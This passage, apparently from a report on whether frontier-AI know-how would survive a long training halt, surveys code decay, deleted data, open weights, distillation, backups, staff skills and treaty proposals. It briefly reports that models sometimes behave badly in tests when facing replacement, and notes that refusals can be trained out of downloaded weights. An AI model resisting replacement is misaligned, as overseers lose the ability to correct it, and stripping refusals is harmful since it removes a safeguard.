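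Other cases fit this pattern badly. If Verhoeven and his colleagues are right about wootz, smiths were still forging blades when the patterns stopped appearing in the steel, and gave up the technique afterwards. In Henrich's model of Tasmania, people lose a skill while they are still using it, because each generation copies it imperfectly. The Inughuit may have stopped building kayaks for lack of wood, and nobody knows which part of Greek fire failed first. The pattern is therefore well supported for modern industry, where records of dates and budgets survive, but is only one plausible explanation for most of the older cases.

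### Kelly's claim that technologies do not die

Kevin Kelly said on the radio that no technology has ever gone extinct worldwide. If he is right, permanent loss hardly ever happens. His book *What Technology Wants*, which KUNC quotes, gives the examples of oxcarts in Burma, basketry across Africa and hand spinning in Bolivia, and says that small groups often keep an old technology alive for heritage or ritual. The book makes a more cautious claim than Kelly did on the radio, saying that a search "almost always" finds someone still making the thing.

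Robert Krulwich, the journalist who challenged Kelly, narrowed his listeners' suggestions to three. According to Physics Today's *Is technology immortal?* (2011), they were the Roman corvus, radium suppositories and the memory device inside a 1950s jukebox, and Kelly answered them all.

Kelly's claim is compatible with nearly every loss in the table because it concerns whether a "species of technology", which can be very broad, is still made anywhere in the world. Techdirt's *Do Tools Ever Die Off?* reports that he also bet on individual tools. Fogbank's species would survive through other warhead materials, but those were no use to engineers who needed one that behaved exactly as the old one had. Patterned wootz counts as surviving because Pendray worked out how to make it, which would not have helped a buyer in 1850. The potter's wheel counts because people elsewhere never stopped using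 it, though Britain did without it for centuries.

Segato's method of petrifying bodies is a better candidate for an extinct technology, since nobody is known to have repeated it. Kelly could still reply that other ways of preserving bodies belong to the same species of technology, and no experiment would settle whether they do.

His examples do show that hobbyists can preserve a technology after its main market has gone. Baskets and hand-spun thread are cheap to make, and one person can make them at home for pleasure or tradition. The practice continues without commercial demand, so the carriers of the know-how do not all decay together. Nuclear submarines lack this protection because nobody builds them as a hobby.

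### How the choice of cases distorts the picture

The most complete losses are missing from the table, because nobody can name a craft that left no product, record or memory. Krulwich's search had the same weakness, because a tool had to be fairly common to appear in the 1895 mail-order catalogue he used. Bone lasts, so archaeologists know that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, but a forgotten way of making nets might have left no trace. The true number of losses is therefore probably higher than the known cases suggest.

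Famous cases, by contrast, exaggerate the losses, because people tend to embellish a good story. NASA did not lose the Saturn V's blueprints in the way people say. Poor management caused much of the Fogbank delay, and GAO thought NNSA might have avoided the delay and the extra cost by following its own plan. The overruns for Fogbank and the Astute are therefore upper limits on the cost of lost know-how.

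A fixed rebuilding schedule preserves a craft only while someone keeps paying for the work. Ise is unusual in having kept its schedule. Yukio Lippit, a Harvard art historian, told The Independent that many other shrines used to be rebuilt regularly but no longer are.

Recoveries also look more complete than they are, because people rarely insist on an exact copy. Visitors accept today's Ise as the ancient shrine, although those who rebuilt it in 1585 were partly guessing. Pendray's team left out the phosphorus that made the old steel hard to forge. NNSA judged the new Fogbank by how well it worked. Someone who broke a halt on frontier AI would likewise want a model as capable as the old ones and would not care whether it was identical.

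## AI ideas, code, data and weights: the layers that can be copied

A developer who broke a halt could start from whatever earlier developers had left behind. Four of frontier AI's six layers (ideas, code, data and weights) are text or computer files, which anyone can copy exactly without understanding them. A copy includes even the details nobody has noticed, so something like Fogbank's impurity would survive in it. But a file is lost if no copies remain, and it is useless to someone without the other things needed to run it.

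### Published ideas and withheld ones

Much of what a developer needs to know is in print. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. In 2022 DeepMind published a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more training text. Training takes roughly this many calculations:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model learns from. DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best results. A developer planning a training run of 10^24 calculations can therefore work out that the model should have about 91 billion parameters and learn from about 1.8 trillion tokens. Developers now often train smaller models on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run, but the rule is still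 a sensible starting point for a newcomer.

Researchers have also published reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Libraries, companies and individuals around the world have copies of these papers, and destroying them all would take something like the social catastrophe that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

Leading companies now publish much less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, design, hardware, data and training method. The company released two open-weight models in August 2025, but Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that it still kept its most valuable intellectual property to itself. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that people can use open-weight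 models but usually cannot see the training data, the code or other important details.

So far, some of the most valuable secrets have not lasted long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several mathematics tests, and published its method. DeepSeek's researchers were training models all the time and, like the Soviet bomb-makers, had the advantage of knowing that it could be done. Their success shows how quickly active researchers can fill a gap in published knowledge, but it is little help in estimating how long their successors would take after twenty years without practice.

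A company's unpublished methods could disappear with the company, much as Greek fire may have disappeared with the Byzantine navy. Unlike someone trying to recreate Greek fire, a new AI developer could fall back on the best published method, but would probably need more chips or more time to get the same result.

### Code that stops running

Anyone can download code for training a small language model. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its best model of 2019, for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips, at a cost of about $43,000, according to Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders (quoted in Willison, 2026). He reports that in January 2026 his open-source program reached a higher combined score on 22 tests after about three hours on one machine with eight chips, for about $73. By March a change of training data had cut the time to about two hours, which would cost about $48 at the same hourly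 price.

Rebuilding the F-1 rocket engine has become harder since the 1970s, while building a GPT-2 has become about 600 times cheaper in seven years. GPT-2 became cheaper because AI developers kept making bigger models with similar methods, and their improvements in chips, software and data also worked for small ones. A halt in AI development would end these improvements.

GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. Karpathy's run took about 24 chip-hours. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the French company trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. That comes to nearly six million chip-hours on newer hardware. Some software for training across thousands of chips is public, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, but the leading companies keep their own versions private.

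Even public code stops working if nobody maintains it. A program depends on libraries, a programming language and particular chips, all of which change. OpenAI's 2019 code for running GPT-2 uses a part of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that Google removed later that year, so the code fails with an error on a current installation. A user can install the old TensorFlow, but it needs an old version of the Python language and doesn't support recent graphics chips. This didn't endanger GPT-2, because programmers soon rewrote the code for other libraries and converted the weights to match.

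Programs that use a closed model over the internet stop working on a date that the model's owner chooses. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched code shared on GitHub for changes that programmers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. He estimated that 82% of the moves to another model came after the old one had shut down. The median change added only 14 lines and deleted six. An AI coding assistant was listed as a co-author on 43% of the changes. Programs built on a specially trained version of a retired model were much harder to move, with a median of nearly 700 new lines, because the special training did not carry over to the replacement.

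Software decay is therefore common but easy to repair while people who understand the program are still around. After a halt of several decades, a developer would face many such failures at once and could not ask the original programmers. An old model that writes code might help a lot, if the developer first repaired the software that runs it. Archives such as Software Heritage, and the film that GitHub stores in an old Arctic coal mine, preserve public code but not the machines it ran on.

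### Training data that developers deleted or withdrew

Developers have already deleted or withdrawn some important training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on two collections of books, Books1 and Books2. Authors later sued the company over its use of books from LibGen, a pirate library. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said it had removed both collections from its systems in July 2022, after taking legal advice and about a year before the first of these lawsuits. Its lawyers said in 2024 that they had not yet found any copies, but by August 2025 the company had recovered both collections and handed them over.

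OpenAI recovered Books1 and Books2, which it had deleted on purpose, but an employee's original download is still missing. According to the same letter, the download was apparently either not kept at the time or left behind when OpenAI moved to new cloud storage, so the move may have destroyed files that nobody had decided to delete.

Companies have legal reasons both to delete such data and to keep it. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) contrasts two rulings. Judge Alsup criticised Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a permanent library after training, while Judge Wang thought OpenAI's deletion of its books could be evidence that it had knowingly infringed copyright. Deletion still seems to be rare. Legal Reader notes that the two book collections are the only training data OpenAI has said it deleted.

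Withdrawing LAION-5B had a different effect because the collection was public, and anyone who had already downloaded it could have kept a copy. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022 as a list of more than five billion web links to images, each with a caption. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material, and LAION took the list offline. It published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. Both versions lose images whenever a website closes or moves an image, because LAION shared links and not the images themselves.

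New web text is also becoming harder to collect legally. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a large public collection of web text from 2019. Within a single year, website owners had barred AI companies' crawlers from at least 5% of all the text in C4, and from more than a quarter of the text from the most important and best-maintained sites. These restrictions don't affect copies that people already have. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has saved public web pages since 2008, and many organisations have copies of its archive.

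Developers can usually manage without a particular collection of training text, because a model doesn't have to learn from the same text as its predecessor. OpenAI never released the web pages it used for GPT-2, and Karpathy matched the model without them. It would be harder to replace data that companies commission or generate themselves, such as solutions written by paid experts and reinforcement learning problems with programs that check the answers. Few copies of such data exist outside the companies. A new developer could make more, but would need experts, money and some idea of which problems are worth including.

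### Weights that anyone can download

A model's weights are an example of the finished product, like a Damascus sword in a museum, except that a user can copy the weights in an afternoon and run the copy.

Several very capable models were available in this way by the end of 2026. The largest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Mistral put the weights of Large 4, which has one trillion parameters, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in late October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion.

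Amazon (2026) published test results for Ergo alongside other downloadable and closed models. The table gives the best score in each group, in percent. The previous-generation closed models are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Best downloadable model | Best closed model | Best closed model of the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Claude Fable 5.2, 75.2 | GPT-5.5, 69.2 |
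| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 | Opus 4.8, 20.8 |
| Amazon's private programming tasks | Ergo, 65.4 | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.3 | GPT-5.5, 55.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Claude Fable 5.2, 70.2 | Opus 4.8, 9.0 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | Ergo, 20.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 72.6 | GPT-5.5, 7.3 |

Amazon ran many of these tests itself, and Ergo leads the other downloadable models on both of Amazon's private tests, so Ergo's exact ranking may be unreliable. But on every test in the table, the best downloadable model beats the previous generation of closed models. If every company deleted its closed models, the best remaining models would be less than one generation behind on these tests, although most of AI's ability to carry out very long tasks would be lost.

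A developer can also train downloaded weights further instead of starting from scratch. Mistral reported that three weeks of extra reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%, but when Amazon ran the benchmark itself, the improved model scored only 30%. Anyone with the weights, enough chips and suitable training problems could try the same.

Running a model of this size takes a lot of expensive hardware, as well as software that spreads the work over many chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) names SGLang and vLLM as the most popular programs for this. Both are free and public, but they depend on other software and need regular updates for new chips. Perfectly preserved weights would be useless to someone without a working program to load them, much as the Babylonian recipes were to readers who took them for medical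 texts.

Nobody can reliably take back weights once they are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a site such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but determined people can still get it from someone who saved a copy. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a halt would make capable AI disappear, even if no company ever releases another model.

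### Weights that one company holds

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the company that owns it, and they lose access when the company retires it. Dong and colleagues examined more than 74,000 papers on language technology and found 20,575 that had used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About a third of these papers relied on at least one model that its owner had since shut down. For 1,348 papers, all of the closed models were gone, so nobody outside the companies can rerun those experiments. Only 14% of the papers' references to closed models gave the exact version.

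A shutdown makes a model unavailable to outsiders, but it doesn't mean that the company has deleted the weights. If the company has kept them, along with software and chips that can run them, it can bring the model back. The public often can't tell whether this is possible. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a collection of text written by language models, includes samples from closed models because its creators cannot store the models themselves. They began too late to include the original GPT-3, which they describe as "probably lost forever". They can't access it, but OpenAI may still have the weights.

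Anthropic has made the clearest promise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users are attached to old models, researchers can still learn from them, models sometimes behave badly in tests when they face replacement, and, more speculatively, the models' welfare might matter. It called the promise a "small and low-cost first step". Storage is cheap, and the main expense is keeping a model available to users. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it declined to promise the same for every model.

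Other companies have said less. According to LatestLY, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would keep the weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. This was a friendly remark about one model, not a policy. Kim compares the retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and mentions a commitment to preserve weights only for Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, also thought the promise went further than anything he had seen from other developers.

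Even Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would end with the company, and it does not cover the data and code used to make each model. Someone who inherited only the weights could run the model and train it further, but would have to pay for another training run to make an equivalent from scratch.

### Distillation: copying what a model can do

Capability can also spread without the weights. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In its simplest form it has three steps:

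1. The developer sends the teacher many questions and saves the answers.
2. The developer discards bad answers, for instance by checking the results of mathematics problems.
3. The student trains on what is left until it tends to produce similar answers.

Somebody who has the teacher's weights can also use its exact probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who popularised distillation in 2015, gave the example of an image-recognition model that might give a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a rubbish truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student trained on these probabilities can learn which mistakes are more reasonable, which it couldn't learn from the correct label, "BMW", alone.

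Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can work better and cost less than having the model rediscover the skill itself. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1, to train smaller models that other companies had released. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning, it solved only 47%.

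Training on a stronger model's answers copies only some of its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters liked their answers. But on tasks the training examples did not cover well, they were hardly any better than before. The model being trained therefore needs to be fairly capable already, and the examples have to cover the skills the developer wants.

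The developer also needs access to the teacher. Companies can forbid distillation in their terms of use and block customers who seem to be doing it. If a halt led companies to switch off their closed models, developers could distill those models only from saved answers. But anyone who keeps a copy of a downloadable model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, can keep using it as a teacher for as long as they can run it.

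### When copies disappear together

Extra copies protect a file very well if each copy's survival is independent of the others'. If each copy has an even chance of being destroyed over some period, the chance of losing all n copies is (1/2)^n, which is one in eight for three copies and about one in a billion for thirty.

In practice, a single event can destroy many copies. Let c be the chance of an event that destroys every copy, and q the chance that any one copy disappears for its own separate reasons. The chance of losing everything is then:

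c + (1 − c) × q^n

The table compares independent copies with copies that also share a 1% risk.

| Copies | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, with a 1% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 30 | about one in a billion | 1.0% |

After about ten copies, more copies hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the risk they share. An eleventh copy in another country, under another owner, would protect against loss better than twenty more in the same building.

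In September 2025, batteries caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon, and the fire destroyed 96 computer systems. According to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, 95 of them had backups. G-Drive, where officials stored their working files, had none, and 858 terabytes were lost. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* puts the number of people affected at 125,000 users, while Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, puts it at about 750,000 officials.

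Tom's Hardware quotes an unnamed source who said that G-Drive was too big to back up. Red Hot Cyber reports instead that backup drives existed but were in the same building and also burned. Officials hoped to recover some of the files from office computers, correspondence and paper, the only copies that had not burned. The other systems had backups but were still slow to recover. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 systems had a standby server ready to take over. About a week after the fire, fewer than a fifth of the affected services were working.

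The lost files took up about as much space as 300 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that kept all its closed weights in one data centre could lose all its models to a much smaller fire.

Copies in different cities can share a risk too, if they belong to the same cloud account. In May 2024 a mistake at Google Cloud deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. UniSuper kept copies in two locations but lost both, because Google's system treated them as parts of one subscription. The fund recovered because it also had backups with a different company.

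A legal order can remove copies that a fire would leave intact. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. Under a halt, governments could issue similar orders for frontier models. Each closed model has one known owner, which would have to delete the original and all backups, wherever they were stored, to comply. Such an order would be much less effective against Kimi K3.1 Pro, because nobody has a list of who has downloaded it.

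## The people who train frontier models, and what a lasting halt would do

An order to delete a company's models would leave its researchers and engineers free to train new ones. A long halt could destroy know-how that no archive preserves if training a frontier model depends mainly on their skill, as MacKenzie and Spinardi thought possible with nuclear weapons, but very little would be lost if it depends mainly on published methods and a large budget.

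### How other developers matched GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It published a paper but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers caught up. DeepMind had a better model after seven months. Meta was the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, and it published its model, OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried but failed.

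Every country that built an atomic bomb after the United States took longer than the Americans had. Meta's copy of GPT-3, by contrast, took fewer people and much less money than the original. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI had a core team of 25 and spent $49 million on computing, including experiments and failed runs, while Meta had a core team of 11 and spent $6 million. Better chips account for much of the saving, and published methods and free software also made the job easier.

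For most developers, the main obstacle to building a very large model was the price of computing, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and machines, but they had not realised how useful such a model would be. Developers now know how useful these models are, and a halt could not make them forget it.

Skill and money could partly replace each other. The study estimates that a developer with about $2 million for computing would have needed people as good as those at the top three to seven AI labs, because it could not afford many mistakes. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. These are rough figures for a model that is now small, but they suggest that expertise helped largely by reducing wasted computing.

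### Keeping a training run going

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's team spent two months training the model on 992 Nvidia processors. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team had to swap out more than 100 machines. According to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, the training job was running 52% to 59% of the time.

The training was also unstable. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, but sometimes the loss shot up instead. The team would go back to a saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and continue. They found that two internal measurements helped them choose a good copy to restart from. Other remedies failed. The team once switched to a simpler training method, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

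This resembles the craft knowledge that Collins found in laser laboratories, except that Meta's team wrote a lot of it down. The team's 114-page logbook covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to the forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. Meta AI released the logbook partly to help newcomers to the field.

Engineers have since automated some of the work. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 newer processors in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and software handled nearly all the recoveries. The subject is also now taught outside the companies. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) is a lecture for people who know supercomputing but may never have trained a large language model. It covers machine failures, saved copies and automatic restarts.

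Most of what Meta's team learned was therefore what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people can write down if they have a reason to. But each increase in scale can bring new problems. Topics in a talk on OPT-175B at the engineering conference @Scale included the limits of applying results from small experiments to large models. Someone who had trained only small models during a halt would not have met every problem that large models cause.

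### What papers leave out

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without looking at their authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (64%). By contrast, none of the laser builders succeeded from written sources alone. When Raff failed, he often suspected that the paper had left out a step or an apparently minor setting. His longest attempt succeeded after four and a half years, on and off.

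Raff tried to reproduce 50 papers and wrote to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, and a reply may have encouraged him to persist, so the information in the replies may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer restarting after a long halt would often have to work without help from the original researchers.

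He never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. He could not tell whether the cause was inadequate software or papers that omitted important details about how the cluster worked. Frontier models need enormous clusters, so this is his most worrying result for anyone planning a restart. But he was working alone, before 2018, and the free software for training on clusters is now much better.

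### Rivals, staff moves and company secrets

Companies that are already training large models can now catch up faster than they did with GPT-3. Within six months of the first release of OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Google, xAI and Anthropic had all released reasoning models.

People who change jobs carry some of this know-how with them. Former OpenAI employees, including the GPT-3 paper's lead author, founded Anthropic in 2021, and by the end of that year the company had trained a model with 52 billion parameters. But hiring from the leading companies does not seem essential. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from overseas.

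No one has published a count of the people who can train a frontier model. At least a dozen organisations train very large models, most of them in the United States and China. The paper on DeepSeek's R1 lists about 200 authors, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000, though many of them probably had little to do with training. A reasonable guess is that several thousand people have worked on such training and a few hundred have directed it. Even a few hundred is several times the estimated number of good American weapons designers in the late 1980s.

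Some of what they know is secret. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, the company has written knowledge that its rivals lack and could use. This knowledge would be easy to preserve through a halt, but only if the company or a successor kept the records.

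### How much of the skill models now hold

AI systems now do some of this research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result, a skill that had seemed especially hard to write down. It used eight research problems on subjects such as choosing training data. In each attempt, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, and the same AI coding agent carried them out, using up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

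The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as these experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months.

The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much a result varied from run to run and ignored any smaller gain, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Efficiency also roughly halved when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, although they tried this on only four problems and the drop could be due to chance. They found no components new to the literature in either the models' work or the experts'.

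TasteVal supplies the problems, so it does not test whether a model can choose a good one. Evidence from management research suggests that models can learn this kind of judgement too. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that eleven frontier models did barely better than chance at judging research ideas in that field. Language models trained further on journals' publication decisions did better than both the frontier models and human experts. Editors have never managed to put this judgement into words, but models could learn it from their decisions. An AI company could likewise preserve some of its researchers' judgement by recording which experiments they chose and what happened, even if the researchers could not explain their choices.

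METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence about work at full scale, though it is harder to interpret. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises its results. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace fell to 1.4 times the previous one when METR included other companies' models, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

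This shows that experienced people work faster with these models, but no public test has measured whether the models could train a successor without those people, or whether newcomers could do so with the models' help. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, so the later a halt began, the more of the necessary skill the models would probably have.

Weights are a product, but they can also preserve some know-how, because a model can do some of a practitioner's work. If a model can carry out a step in training, the ability to do that step survives even after practitioners retire, as long as somebody has the weights and a machine that can run them. However, an old model would have no information about chips and software developed after it was trained. Some models might also refuse to help, as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 did on one of TasteVal's eight problems, though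 a developer with the weights could often remove such refusals with further training.

### Whether people are losing the skill

People who hand work over to AI may become worse at it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall.

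There is also experimental evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. Some participants asked the assistant for explanations and still did well, so the loss is not inevitable.

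Neither study involved people who train frontier models, and both measured effects over short periods. The longer-term concern is that nobody will train the next generation of workers. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which automating entry-level work raises output immediately but leaves younger workers with less tacit skill. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that this is already happening, because firms are hiring fewer junior staff while relying on experts who developed their judgement before AI.

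The engineers who trained OPT-175B by hand could have started again without any AI help. If their successors at AI companies have only supervised AI agents, they might not be able to, and their know-how would depend on the survival of the models. A halt that removed both the people and the models would then destroy more know-how than a halt in 2022 could have, though downloadable models would be hard to remove.

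### How demand could end

Most modern losses of know-how began when customers stopped paying, and there is no sign of that in AI. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026.

Demand for today's training skills could still end if a different method produced equally capable systems more cheaply. The old skills might then disappear without any loss of capability.

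The other possibility is a ban, which would stop people from training new models while they still wanted them. The fullest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

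Under an agreement like MIRI's, nobody could legally train frontier models or teach the skill by apprenticeship. But many related skills would stay in use. Companies would still need engineers to run existing models on thousands of chips, and supercomputing centres would still have to deal with failing machines. Universities could presumably teach the published methods and train small models, depending on how broadly the coalition defined dangerous research. The coalition's inspectors would also have to know what a forbidden training run looks like.

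A treaty might also contain exceptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the models for the 2023 draft, lets countries make small amounts of banned chemicals to develop protection against them, which presumably keeps some chemists in practice. An exception for AI safety research could do the same for people who train models.

Existing models would also continue to earn money, unlike the F-1 engine after NASA stopped buying it. An AI company under a ban could therefore afford to keep its tools and staff, and it would have a reason to do so if it expected the ban to end.

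### Halts of two, ten and thirty years

Nobody has ever stopped training frontier models, so any forecast is an inference from other evidence. The estimates below assume that governments enforce a ban on training, leave existing models in use and later lift the ban, and that developers can then get enough chips. The third column also assumes that chips keep improving during the halt, doubling the computing a dollar buys every two and a half years. The last column is an informed guess at how long a well-funded developer would take to train a new model as good as the best of 2026.

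| Length of halt | Age of someone who was 30 at the start | Computing per dollar | Time to match 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 32 | 1.7 times as much | Less than a year |
| 10 years | 40 | 16 times as much | One to two years |
| 30 years | 60 | About 4,000 times as much | One to five years |

Two years into a halt, nearly everyone who had trained a frontier model would still be available. The aircraft contractors RAND consulted thought that most know-how is lost within a year or two, as teams break up, but AI companies could afford to prevent some of this. When training resumed, the teams would need to adapt their code to newer chips and get used to working together again. They might also be overconfident, as American weapons designers were after the testing pause that began in 1958.

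After a ten-year halt, most of the people who train frontier models would still be of working age, but many would have moved to other fields. Private training code would need repairs to run on the machines then in use, and some unpublished methods might have been lost when companies closed. Developers would have to relearn how to manage very large training runs. The American effort to stay ready for nuclear tests suggests that paying for readiness may not be enough to maintain it.

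Cheaper computing would have the opposite effect. Rethink Priorities estimates that four moderately experienced people could match some of the world's best teams if they had five times the computing budget. At the rate assumed in the table, a fixed budget buys five times as much computing after about six years. By year ten, a less skilled team could make up for its mistakes by running more experiments. Surviving models could also help repair the old code.

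After a thirty-year halt, an engineer who was 30 when it began would be 60 and would not have trained a frontier model since. Younger engineers would know the methods from textbooks, small experiments and old models. They would have to relearn almost everything about large runs that nobody had written down or automated. But a run that cost $100 million before the halt would then cost about $25,000, so they could afford to fail many times. It might also fit on a few machines instead of thousands, which would make much of the skill of keeping a huge cluster running unnecessary.

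The thirty-year estimate depends heavily on chips continuing to improve. If they did not, newcomers would need clusters as large as those of 2026 and would have few experienced people to learn from. They could then plausibly need five years or more, similar to the four to nine years that later nuclear programmes needed for their first bomb. If chips did keep improving, a halt would become harder to maintain over time, because the falling cost of a training run would outweigh the loss of know-how.

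## Chips and the factories that make them

Anyone who restarted frontier AI after a long halt would need chips. Papers, code and weights survive as long as somebody keeps a copy, but only a few factories can make the chips that frontier models run on. Of the six layers, chips look most like the historical losses. The main difference is that demand for chips would not disappear if AI development stopped.

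### From a design file to a working chip

An MIT thesis written at Intel, Fong's *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (1998), describes the basic cycle of chipmaking. Circuits have become far denser since then, but the cycle is much the same:

1. Designers at a company such as Nvidia describe the circuit in computer files. A specialist turns the files into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer.
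2. The factory deposits a thin film of material on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, the photoresist.
3. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the photoresist. A developer then washes away the parts that will dissolve.
4. Other machines etch away the uncovered material, or dope the silicon by adding atoms that change how it conducts.
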